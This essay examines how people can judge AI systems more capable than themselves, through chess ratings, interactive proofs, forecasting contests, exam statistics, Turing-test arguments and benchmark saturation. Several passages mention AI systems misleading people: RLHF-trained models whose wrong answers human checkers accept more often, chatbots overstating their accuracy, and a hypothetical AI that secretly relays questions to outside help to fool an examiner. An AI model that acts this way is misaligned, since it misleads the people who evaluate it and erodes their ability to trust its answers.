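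Confidence has a similar effect. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that raters noticed fewer factual errors in answers with an assertive tone. People's confidence is at least loosely connected with their knowledge, but chatbots can be confident about anything. Dunning made up a phrase about eating a taco upside down and asked a chatbot what people mean by it, and the chatbot explained that it was a playful way of recommending a new perspective. He also mentions Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard specialist questions, on which the worst chatbots of April 2025 got 3% right and reported getting over 80%.

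Developers can make this worse without meaning to, because they often train models on human ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to difficult reading and programming questions. Training on human approval did not make the model correct more often, but people accepted its wrong answers more often.

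### What carries over to a machine

Cues such as vocabulary help people judge each other's intelligence because they correlate with ability. Someone with a large vocabulary has usually read a lot and remembered it, and tends to do well on other mental tests. This correlation is much weaker in language models. Even a small model has a larger vocabulary than almost any human, spells perfectly and never loses track of a sentence. Strong and weak models mostly share these traits, so the traits are of little use for telling them apart.

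Delivery is even less informative. Speech software can read text aloud with flawless articulation whichever model wrote it, and an animated face can keep looking at the listener while it talks. If an actor's voice makes a job candidate seem more intelligent, a pleasant synthetic voice probably does the same for a chatbot. The machine can also drop any of these cues on request, as Turing allowed his machine to pause and misspell words.

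What a speaker says is the cue that carries over best from people to machines, provided the judge can assess it. Even then, a language model may have memorized an explanation of symmetry that a stranger on video would have had to work out. A problem the judge invented herself would be more revealing. She might ask how to seat eleven relatives at three tables, given a list of who can't sit next to whom, and then check the plan against the list.

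## Can you recognise an ability that you do not have?

People can often recognise a correct solution that they would never have found themselves. For example, checking a seating plan for eleven relatives who don't all get along is much easier than drawing one up, and the same is true of many harder problems. The argument that nobody can recognise an intelligence greater than their own is still partly right.

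### Unpredictable moves

If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot predict all its moves. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, makes this argument. The entry is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An editor once rejected Vinge's idea for a story about a person with superhuman intelligence, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

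A chess program's moves can be hard for a weak player to judge even after it has made them, because a brilliant queen sacrifice looks much like a blunder.

The principle applies only to games too complicated to play perfectly. At noughts and crosses, a person who knows the basic strategy can hold any machine to a draw. One reader of the entry also objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program by hand. That is true in theory, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person examining one position a second would need more than 1,100 years to work out a move that took the machine three minutes.

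Being hard to predict isn't a sign of ability, since a player who moves at random is also hard to predict. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a system that is less competent than people overall but keeps surprising them because it looks for solutions where they would not. A judge who mistakes its strangeness for great ability will overrate it.

### Predictable outcomes

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, accepts that he can't predict a stronger chess player's moves but argues that he still knows something. He imagines Garry Kasparov playing "Mr. G", a grandmaster who isn't in the running for world champion. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and he would guess either player's next move by looking for the best one he could find. His belief that Kasparov is better is about how the game will end. He expects Kasparov to win, and a draw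 or a win for Mr. G would count against his prediction.

He compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in a strange city. He can't say whether the friend will turn left or right at the next junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport, and would be just as confident if they had set out from somewhere else. He does have to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, and can plan well enough and knows the city well enough to get him there.

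This state of mind is called Vingean uncertainty. The more able we think an agent is, the less sure we are of its next action and the more sure we are of the result. Suppose that on every turn you estimate the probability of each move Kasparov might make, and a machine picks a move at random with those probabilities. You would have the same expectations about any single move from the machine as from Kasparov, but you would bet on Kasparov to beat Mr. G and on the machine to lose. When Kasparov makes a move you thought unlikely, he has probably seen something you missed, but when the machine makes one, it has probably blundered.

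Some of Yudkowsky's readers were unconvinced. One pointed out that a pinball bounces unpredictably and still ends up in the hole at the bottom, though gravity isn't intelligent. Another answered this well by saying that if you know the odds of every bounce, you can work out where the ball will finish without assuming it has a goal. Knowing the odds of each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to predict how the game will end, as the random machine shows.

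A system can reach a predictable result by unpredictable steps without being intelligent. A thermostat will keep a room at 20°C, but nobody can say when it will switch the heating on without knowing the weather. Kasparov's result is impressive because it is difficult to achieve against a grandmaster who is doing his best to prevent it. A judge who can't play chess well needs some way of knowing how difficult it is, and usually relies on how other people have fared when they tried.

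### How many games it takes

Chess organisations turn results into ratings by a method named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, her expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a gap of 100 points, this gives 0.64.

A player who scores 64% against her opponent is clearly better, but you can't tell from one game. Suppose there are no draws. In 50 games she should win about 32. Two evenly matched players would win 25 each on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 (half the square root of 50), so 32 wins is two standard deviations above an even score. If the players were equally good, a given player would still win at least 32 games in about 3% of 50-game matches.

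More generally, if the stronger player wins a share *p* of the games, their expected score is two standard deviations above an even score after 1/(p − ½)<sup>2</sup> games.

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player | Decisive games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% | 196 |
| 100 | 64% | 51 |
| 200 | 76% | 15 |
| 400 | 91% | 6 |

Even these numbers are a little optimistic. A player with a true score of 64% will win fewer than 32 of her 50 games nearly half the time. A judge needs about 130 games to have a 90% chance of seeing a result at least two standard deviations above an even score.

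A judge rated 1500 at chess can find out which of two grandmasters, rated 2500 and 2600, is stronger by having them play each other. About 50 games will do, and she only has to recognise checkmate. If she played them herself, she would score about three points per thousand games against the weaker one and two against the stronger, according to the rating formula, so she would need something like 10,000 games against each to tell them apart. Yudkowsky's conjecture that people can't distinguish levels far above their own may be right about a judge's impressions, but it doesn't apply to a judge who can arrange a match.

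### The two balls

A verifier is anyone who checks an answer or a claimed ability, whether or not she could produce the answer herself. A well-known example from computer science shows that a verifier may need to know very little.

A colour-blind man has two balls that seem identical to him. His friend tells him that one is red and the other green. To test her, he holds up one ball in each hand, puts both behind his back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then he holds them up again and asks whether he swapped them. If his friend can see the colours, she is right every time. If she can't, she has to guess, and her chance of getting 20 answers right in a row is 1/2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million.

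The man still can't see any difference between the balls. But he knows whether he swapped them, and his friend doesn't unless she can tell the balls apart. He has to make sure that she can't find out in any other way, such as from a mirror behind him. He uses a coin to decide whether to swap because people who try to swap at random tend to fall into patterns.

He has established only that his friend can tell the balls apart somehow, perhaps by a scratch he hadn't noticed. Wrong answers would establish even less, because a friend who saw the colours could give them on purpose.

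### Answers that are easy to check

In many problems, the answer itself does the work of the coin. At a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in 1903, Frank Nelson Cole showed that

2<sup>67</sup> − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

According to a story told by the mathematician Eric Temple Bell, Cole multiplied the two factors on a blackboard in silence, and later said that finding them had taken him "three years of Sundays". A patient schoolchild could check the factors in an afternoon by doing the same multiplication.

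Cole didn't choose the number to suit himself, which matters because anyone can multiply two large primes together, announce the product and then pretend to discover its factors. A verifier testing an AI system by factoring should pick the number herself, or use one that others have already failed to factor.

In the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow imagines being asked to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. He explains that nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But if someone hands you a list of 300 names, you can check it by looking up only 44,850 pairs.

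Nobody has proved that finding such a list is harder than checking it, though it seems obvious. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose answers are easy to check also has answers that are easy to find. If P = NP, they all do, and a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof isn't too long, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). Most experts think P does not equal NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is 96% confident of this, as he writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

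### Weak verifiers and strong provers

If someone claims that no group of 300 mutual friends exists, there is no obvious list they could hand over as proof. Computer scientists have found that a conversation can sometimes provide convincing evidence for a claim like this. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited ability tries to convince a verifier who can do only modest calculations. The verifier asks questions that depend on her own secret coin tosses.

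The two-ball test is a simple case, and there is a similar test in mathematics. Suppose a prover claims that two networks of dots and lines are really different, so that no relabelling of the dots would turn one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which network it came from. If the networks are different, a strong enough prover can always tell. If they are the same network with different labels, the shuffled copy matches both equally well and the prover can only guess.

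A cleverer method lets the verifier check a sum that has too many terms for her to add up. Suppose a prover claims that exactly S of the 2<sup>100</sup> ways of setting 100 switches satisfy a list of rules. The verifier can turn the rules into a polynomial g that equals 1 for every setting that satisfies them and 0 for the rest. The prover is then claiming that the values of g over all the settings add up to S.

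The prover leaves the first switch as an unknown, z, adds up g over the settings of the other 99, and sends the resulting polynomial, p(z), to the verifier, who checks that p(0) + p(1) = S. If S is wrong, the true polynomial would fail this check, so the prover has to send a false one. The verifier then picks a random number r from an enormous range and asks the prover to justify the value p(r), which is a claim of the same kind about 99 switches. Two different polynomials of degree 30 agree at no more than 30 points, so a false polynomial almost certainly gives a false value at r, and the prover has to lie again.

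After 100 rounds, no switches are left. The verifier calculates g herself at the numbers she picked, which exposes the lie. If both sides calculate with remainders modulo a prime larger than 2<sup>100</sup>, and no polynomial has a degree above 30, the probability that a false claim goes undetected is less than one in 10<sup>26</sup>.

Fortnow, Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed this kind of proof around 1990, and Adi Shamir soon extended it to every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include deciding who wins from a given position in chess-like games on boards of any size, provided the games can't last too long. A poor player could in theory satisfy herself that White is winning without understanding why, though the prover would first have to solve the game.

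A verifier can tolerate a test that is often wrong if she can repeat it. In *The QMA Singularity*, Aaronson describes a quantum version in which Arthur, the verifier, checks a message from the wizard Merlin. If Merlin's claim is false, Arthur accepts it with probability at most 1/3. This figure is only a convention, because Arthur can make the error as small as he likes by repeating the check.

All of this requires a claim that someone can state exactly, such as a claim about a polynomial. "This is the best treatment for your back" is too imprecise to check this way.

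### Novices and experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman discusses less exact claims in his 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* He asks whether a novice can have good reason to believe one expert over another when the two disagree about something she knows little about.

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can assess it, and exoteric if a novice can. A statement can change from one to the other. The prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130 is esoteric now, because most people have no way of working it out. It will be exoteric on the day, when anyone in Santa Fe can look up and see. If an astronomer's predictions keep coming true, a novice can conclude that the astronomer knows something, without learning any astronomy.

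This gives the novice a track record, which Goldman thought might be her best evidence. He says she can also listen to the experts' arguments and notice whether one has an answer to everything the other says. She can find out what other experts think, look at the two experts' qualifications and other appraisals of them, and ask whether either has something to gain.

The arguments are risky evidence when one of the experts is a language model, because training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing, as Wen and colleagues found. Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence than it looks if they aren't independent. If one expert repeats whatever another says, her agreement adds nothing, because she would agree even if he were wrong. Language models learn from much the same text, so agreement among five of them may not be much stronger evidence than one model's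 answer.

### The proofs of November 2026

Fortnow and his colleagues first used their method of checking sums on the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) is also about the permanent. In it, Fortnow describes what he calls, for now, the year's most important result in complexity theory.

For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the permanent is ad + bc. The better-known determinant is ad − bc. For a table of 20 rows and columns, each formula adds or subtracts about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> products, but a shortcut computes the determinant in only a few thousand steps. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using addition and multiplication, a statement written as VP ≠ VNP. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of the conjecture, and OpenAI released another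 later the same day. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps needed for the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. It leaves open whether the number must grow as fast as in the best known method, which takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps for n rows.

Very few people could have found these proofs, and not many more could follow them. But both come with a version in Lean, a computer language in which every step is explicit enough for a small program to check. This check doesn't depend on the reader's mathematical ability, and Aaronson writes that it certifies the proofs well beyond what a mathematics journal would normally demand.

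The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 points out in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) that Lean can check all 73,000 lines of Anthropic's proof but can't check whether the theorem proved is the one the paper describes. A person has to read the formal statement to make sure that no definition has changed and no extra assumption has been added. This takes some mathematics, though much less than finding the proof, because the statement and its definitions are far shorter.

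Experts also accept proofs that they haven't understood. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen discusses an AI proof of a theorem he had left open in 2016. He presumes the proof is correct, partly because of the Lean version, but expects to need some time to digest it. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he hadn't verified the proof himself but that it was safe to consider the hypothesis dead. Other researchers had already posted simpler proofs of their own, which is much stronger evidence than if they had merely agreed.

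A person can check every step of a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a manuscript as a new graduate student in 1985, until he felt sure that each step was right. When his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof, Fortnow "had nothing".

Formal checking can also convince the person who wrote a proof. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) mentions that Thomas Hales used it to convince the world of his proof about the densest way to stack spheres, while Peter Scholze wanted to convince himself. Scholze, one of the most admired mathematicians alive, relied on a verifier that can't do mathematics to check his own work.

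A proof is better evidence of ability than a chess game because nobody produces 73,000 correct lines by luck. One success is enough to show ability, so it doesn't matter much if a company publishes only its successes. OpenAI's AI solved under 10% of the open problems it received before the company's big release in October, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), but those failures don't invalidate the solutions it found.

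The proofs of VP ≠ VNP establish a lower bound on AI ability in one domain. The systems that produced them, with all the computing power behind them, can prove at least one theorem that specialists had failed to prove for 47 years. This is enough to show that the systems are better at proving theorems than nearly any human judge, but not that they would give better advice about a job offer.

### Forecasting contests

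Forecasting is closer to ordinary judgement, and Goldman's eclipse example is a good model for it. Few people can estimate the chance that a government will fall by March, but anyone can check in April whether it did.

A forecaster's score means little by itself because it depends on how hard the questions are. Someone who forecasts only that the sun will rise tomorrow will never be wrong. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten) that forecasters therefore have to compete on the same questions, just as chess players have to play each other.

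The forecasting website Metaculus does this each season with about fifty questions in its Metaculus Cup. In spring 2026, humans took the top two places and an AI system came third. Metaculus users put the chance of a bot winning the summer cup at 15%. A bot did win, for the first time, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The news agency AFP reported in October that AI systems had also taken second place.

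Luck plays a large part in these contests. Partway through the summer Cup, only two of the humans from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. Finishing first is evidence of skill, but winning one season is closer to winning one chess tournament than to winning the 50-game match.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a closer comparison by Metaculus between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 93% of the time, so the result was effectively a tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

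The four best individual forecasters were still human, and adding more bots didn't help, as a team of all 274 lost by about 12 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from a separate set of questions. ("Superforecasters" are people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests.) In 2026 the best AI systems seem to forecast about as well as the best people.

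Most people forecast much worse than that. A judge can learn that a system is better than she is by entering the same contest and comparing scores, even if the system doesn't beat the champions. If she loses to the professionals by a wide margin while the bots tie with them, she knows that the bots are better than she is at questions of that kind.

The tie tells us less about how intelligent the bots are compared with the professionals. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Scott Alexander quotes, argue that people already forecast almost as well as possible, because much of what happens is random. If they are right, even a superintelligence would beat the professionals by very little.

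### Where checking fails

The contests mostly use questions whose answers become known within months. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that this limits what anyone can conclude from the contests. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in making it because it sells the forecasts of human superforecasters.

Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. One gave 7% and the other 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. In 2040 we will know whether it happened, but we will have learned little about who was the better forecaster. If colds don't halve, as all three expect, the result will favour the 7% forecast over the 8.8% one by a factor of about 1.02 (93/91.2). Forecasters need to answer many questions to build a track record, and a person seeking advice about the next twenty years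 can't wait for many twenty-year forecasts to resolve.

A good record on short questions may not carry over. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that about a year earlier AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. He also notes that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems by the end of the year. In September, an AI solved one of these seven famous problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

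Strategy is also hard to judge because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. If a company follows a machine's plan and does well, it might have done better with a different plan. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get round this with *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on. And a real company's directors may make only a handful of large decisions in their careers, far too few for anyone to tell skill from luck.

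Judging a plan before anyone carries it out is harder still. Arbital gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to people in the eleventh century. They would understand a scheme for cooling a house with river water, but they wouldn't know enough physics to see why the sketch was any good. They would feel the cold air if somebody built the air conditioner and switched it on, but testing a plan to reorganise an army by carrying it out may be a disaster.

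A judge who can't check advice can only judge it by her own opinion, and Dunning's experiments show how people treat answers that differ from theirs. Scott Alexander, for example, asked the two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause in which his movement has invested heavily. They put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably outside what they were good at, and admitted that he had rejected them the first time they seriously challenged his worldview. He may well have been right to reject them, but he couldn't have looked up the answer to find out.

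Waiting doesn't help in matters of taste either. A wine taster can prove that she can tell two wines apart in the same way as the friend with the two balls: someone else tosses a coin to decide which wine to pour and keeps the result secret. After 20 correct answers, even a person to whom all red wine tastes the same should accept that she notices something he doesn't. But if she adds that the first wine is better, he can't check that claim with the same test. The same goes for a machine that prefers one ending of a novel to another. A reader might come to agree with it, either because the machine has better taste or because it argues well.

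## How much can a short conversation reveal about ability?

A person who talks to a system for five minutes may learn very little about its ability if it is much more capable than she is, even if it tries its hardest on every question. Examiners have the same problem with very strong students, and the mathematics of exams shows how severe it can become.

### Twenty questions

In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model of test results that puts candidates and questions on one scale. If a candidate has ability θ and a question has difficulty b, the candidate's chance of getting it right is

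P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − b)</sup>)

A candidate whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly, and each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7. This is the chess rating formula again, with the question in place of the opponent. One unit of ability equals about 174 rating points.

A question reveals most about someone's ability when it is hard to predict whether they will answer correctly. Statisticians measure the information in the answer as p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a right answer. As *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) explains, this is greatest when p is one half and approaches zero as the outcome becomes certain. Asking university students for 7 × 8 reveals almost nothing about their mathematics, and neither does asking ten-year-olds to solve a differential equation. The information from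 separate questions adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability, which is roughly how far off the estimate tends to be, is one divided by the square root of the total.

Now imagine an examiner who can set and mark questions only up to difficulty 2, and who asks 20 of them at that level.

| Candidate's ability | Chance of getting each question right | Standard error | Chance of a perfect score |
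|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.45 | one in a million |
| 4 | 88% | 0.69 | 8% |
| 6 | 98% | 1.7 | 70% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 4.5 | 95% |

She can easily tell the candidate of ability 2 from the candidate of ability 4, since they will get about 10 and 18 questions right. The candidates of ability 6 and 8 are just as far apart on the scale, but both will usually get everything right. If she first thought a candidate was equally likely to be a 6 or an 8, a perfect score should raise the probability she gives to an 8 to only 58%. To measure an 8 as precisely as she measures a 2, she would need about 2,000 questions of this difficulty.

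This is a ceiling effect, in which a test fails to separate strong candidates because they all get nearly everything right. A perfect score sets a lower bound on ability, since anyone below 3.8 would achieve it less than 5% of the time, but it sets no upper bound. The ability that best fits a perfect score is infinite, and Winsteps, a program that fits Rasch's model, leaves perfect scorers out while it estimates everyone else, according to its help page *Extreme scores*.

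Examiners still have to give these candidates a number. *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores* describes one convention, which is to subtract half a mark from the perfect score. With 20 questions of difficulty 2, this gives an ability of 5.7. Some examiners subtract a quarter of a mark instead, which gives 6.4. Either way, everyone with a perfect score gets the same number, whatever their real ability.

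### What five minutes leaves out

Twenty questions is a lot for a five-minute conversation. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, guessed that an hour of typed conversation would contain perhaps 100 sentences. That makes about eight in five minutes, or four questions and four answers. With only four questions of difficulty 2, candidates of ability 4, 6 and 8 get full marks 60%, 93% and 99% of the time. A language model types much faster than a person, so the examiner could paste in all 20 questions at once, but she would still have to read and mark the answers.

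Marking errors matter more as candidates get better. Suppose the examiner marks one right answer in 20 as wrong. The candidate of ability 8 averages only 0.05 real mistakes in 20 questions, but the examiner marks about one right answer wrong, so about 95% of the answers she marks wrong are right. The chance of a perfect score falls to 34% for an 8 and 25% for a 6, and a mark of 19 is now very weak evidence of either's ability. Her errors may not be random, either. If she treats disagreement as a sign of error, as many people in Dunning's experiments seemed to, she will take marks off an answer that is better than hers.

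Rasch's model also assumes that a test measures a single ability and that each answer is independent of the others. Conversations rarely meet these assumptions, because people ask about things they know and then ask follow-up questions. If answers on the same topic have a correlation of 0.3, then 20 questions on that topic reveal about as much about a candidate's general ability as three questions on unrelated topics. Someone who spends five minutes discussing Portuguese wine with a chatbot has mostly learned how much it knows about Portuguese wine. A narrow choice of topic is a bigger problem with AI systems than with people, because the abilities of AI systems vary more between topics.

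The examiner can partly avoid the ceiling by setting problems that she can't solve but whose answers she can check, such as finding the factors of a large number. A right answer to one problem of difficulty 7 is 2.7 times as likely from a candidate of ability 8 as from one of ability 6, whereas a perfect score on all 20 of her ordinary questions is only 1.4 times as likely. On 20 problems of difficulty 7, the two candidates would average about 15 and 5 right answers. But five minutes may be enough for only one or two such problems, and most problems of this kind are in mathematics, programming or puzzles. She also needs some idea of how hard they are, because a problem that would take her a week may take anyone with the right software a second.

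### Aunt Bertha's answers

These calculations assume that right answers come from an ability that will keep producing them. In his 1981 paper, Block describes a machine for which this is false, a detailed version of the lookup table that Shannon and McCarthy had imagined. He uses it to argue against the idea that anything that can reply sensibly to whatever people type is intelligent. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all.

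Block's programmers write down every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one side's remarks make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might give the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. When the interrogator responds, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types the fourth. It can continue like this for the full hour, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness in the conversation came from the programmers.

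The same trick works for a conversation of any fixed length. One might object that the interrogator should stop at a random time, so that the programmers could never know how much to write. Block replies that people have limits too, since few of them could pass a test that lasted 90 years. This seems right about the concept of intelligence, but it is less helpful to an examiner who wants to know what the candidate will do next. A person who has talked sensibly for an hour can nearly always manage another ten minutes, but a machine programmed for an hour has no replies recorded after that.

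Block also imagines a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, as white on one board and black on the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. He is certain to score one point out of two, an excellent result against grandmasters, even if he knows almost nothing about chess. An AI system that secretly passes its questions to a chess program or a human expert could mislead an examiner in the same way. This matters only if she wants to know what the system can do without that help. If the system will always have the help, it counts towards the system's ability.

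### How big would the table have to be?

Block calculates that his machine would need about 10<sup>1500</sup> recorded conversations. Nobody could build it, but his argument only requires it to be logically possible. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber uses the machine's size to defend Turing's test. He accepts that Block's machine is conceivable but argues that a conversation can show that the candidate isn't such a machine.

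Shieber compares the test to an interactive proof like the one with the two balls. His argument has two steps, and he explains the first with a dartboard. Part of the board is red, but you don't know how much. If you throw 100 darts at random and 75 land in the red, then probably more than half the board is red. The board stands for all possible conversations, and each dart is one conversation. A machine that can handle no more than half of all possible conversations has at most about a 1 in 500 chance of doing well in 75 out of 100 random ones. For 750 out of 1,000, the chance is at most about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup>.

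The second step is to show that a lookup table would need too much storage. A machine that only looks up its replies needs an entry for each conversation it can manage, including those that nobody tries. English carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of plausible texts roughly doubles with each character. Shieber generously estimates that the universe can hold at most 10<sup>200</sup> bits, which is about 2<sup>670</sup>. A table for conversations of some 670 characters, or 140 words, would therefore fill the universe. Even if the estimate were too low by 1,000 orders of magnitude, a table for conversations of 4,000 characters would not fit.

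Shieber concludes that less than a minute of spoken conversation would expose the table. Typing 140 words at 40 words a minute would take three and a half minutes, not counting the wait for replies. He also gives a tighter limit from physics, 10<sup>120</sup> bits, which reduces the requirement to about 400 characters, or two minutes of typing.

The argument is much stronger against machines that people can build. A language model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits. By Shieber's reasoning, a table of that size could only cover conversations of up to about 44 characters, roughly the length of "Why did the Romans make their roads straight?" A model that can answer longer questions on any subject must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

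A machine that passes the test may still have memorised a good deal. Block suggests a hybrid machine that uses a small table of stored replies and ELIZA's tricks for everything else. He points out that it would only have to do as well as real people, who misread questions and get bored. Shieber's probabilities hold if the interrogator draws her questions at random from all possible conversations, but real interrogators often start with "Hi, how are you?", and a small table can cover many exchanges of that kind.

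The randomness also makes a conversation better evidence for the person who had it than for anyone else. If you read a company's published transcript, you can't tell whether the questions were unpredictable or chosen because the system handles them well. Shieber calls the second case a "cooked demo" and says the only way to be sure is to ask the questions yourself.

*On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) responds to Block differently, by arguing for a rule against tables that sentient beings made by acting out the replies. This rule would exclude the table made by Block's programmers. Neither the rule nor Shieber's arithmetic measures how able a candidate is. Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's objection, and a person of average intelligence would also pass his test.

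### Flugblogs

An examiner who wants unpredictable questions could make up words. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, the psychologist Robert French (1990) suggests asking both witnesses to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most English speakers think it would be awful, perhaps because it reminds them of "ugly", "blob" and "bog", but "Flugly" sounds quite plausible as a child's name for a teddy bear.

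French calls such questions subcognitive, because the answers depend on associations that people aren't aware of. The questions can also use everyday words, as in "Rate dry leaves as hiding places". Before the test, the interrogator asks a group of people 50 to 100 of these questions. She then asks the two witnesses the same questions and identifies as the human the one whose answers are closer to the group's average. French argues that a machine could answer like a person only if it had lived like one. Even a human being with eyes on its knees would give itself away, he argues, because it would have had different experiences of cycling and wearing trousers.

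French accepts that a machine which passed would be intelligent. His objection, much like one Turing himself raised, is that an intelligent machine could still fail. He illustrates this with a story about an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. The islanders agree to say that a machine can fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jets and bats all fail this test. French thinks Turing's test similarly detects only intelligence "as practiced by a human being", and one from the right culture. It also doesn't measure degrees of intelligence, although most people would say that a dog has more intelligence than a sparrow and less than an eight-year-old child.

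Under Rasch's model, the Flugblogs question is a poor test of ability because the chance of the expected answer doesn't rise with ability. A brilliant physicist who grew up speaking only Korean might do worse on it than an average ten-year-old in Ohio. French doubts that anyone can remove such questions from the test, since even an ordinary request for an analogy draws on a lifetime of associations. He is probably right about open conversation, but his objection doesn't apply to every question. Whether a seating plan keeps the quarrelling relatives apart, for example, doesn't depend on where its author grew up.

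French's prediction about machines has held up less well than his point about what the questions measure. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he still maintained that no computer without human experience could pass a rigorous test. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a program without a body could use statistics to find the associations in a large collection of text. French and a colleague tried out Turney's program and described the results in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*. People thought lawyers were most like slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks, while the program's closest matches were computers, cats and telephones.

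French won the argument over Turney's program, but Turney's general idea now looks better. Language models learn from far more text, and any good one will rate a lawyer as more like a shark than like a telephone. If a machine can learn to answer these questions by reading, a right answer isn't even good evidence of a human upbringing.

### When benchmarks stop working

Professional testers have far more time and many more questions than someone chatting to a machine, but they can also fail to tell the most capable systems apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and found that 29 were highly saturated, meaning the best models' scores were too close together to distinguish the models reliably.

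The measure compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the error expected from a test of that size. It treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had only 100, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. If the best model scores 92% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 90%, the expected error in the gap is about 4 points, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated. If all 10,000 questions counted in full, the error would be 0.4 points and the same gap would be clear. The figure of 29 is rough because only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same category when every question counts in full, although their order changes little.

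Some common remedies for saturation don't seem to help. Benchmarks that ask for free answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, which suggests that open conversation may not avoid the problem. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference either, though the sample included only four private benchmarks. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, and so were those that experts had compiled.

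Human graders can also reach a ceiling. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), people graded models' free answers in six subjects by comparing them with experts' answers. The top group seems to have contained eight models, and all 28 pairs of them were equivalent to within five percentage points. This held even in a check that excluded the most extreme grader, which still had more than 28,000 grades. The eight models may have been equally good at those questions, but they may also have differed in ways that harder questions would have shown.

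Developers tend to drop a benchmark once it stops separating their models. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, used to be a standard comparison, but several models now score above 90% on it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. Indian models do best on these two tests, so anyone comparing them with the leading models lacks the most obvious common measure. A missing score doesn't prove that a test has stopped separating models, since a developer might also leave it out to save money or to look better.

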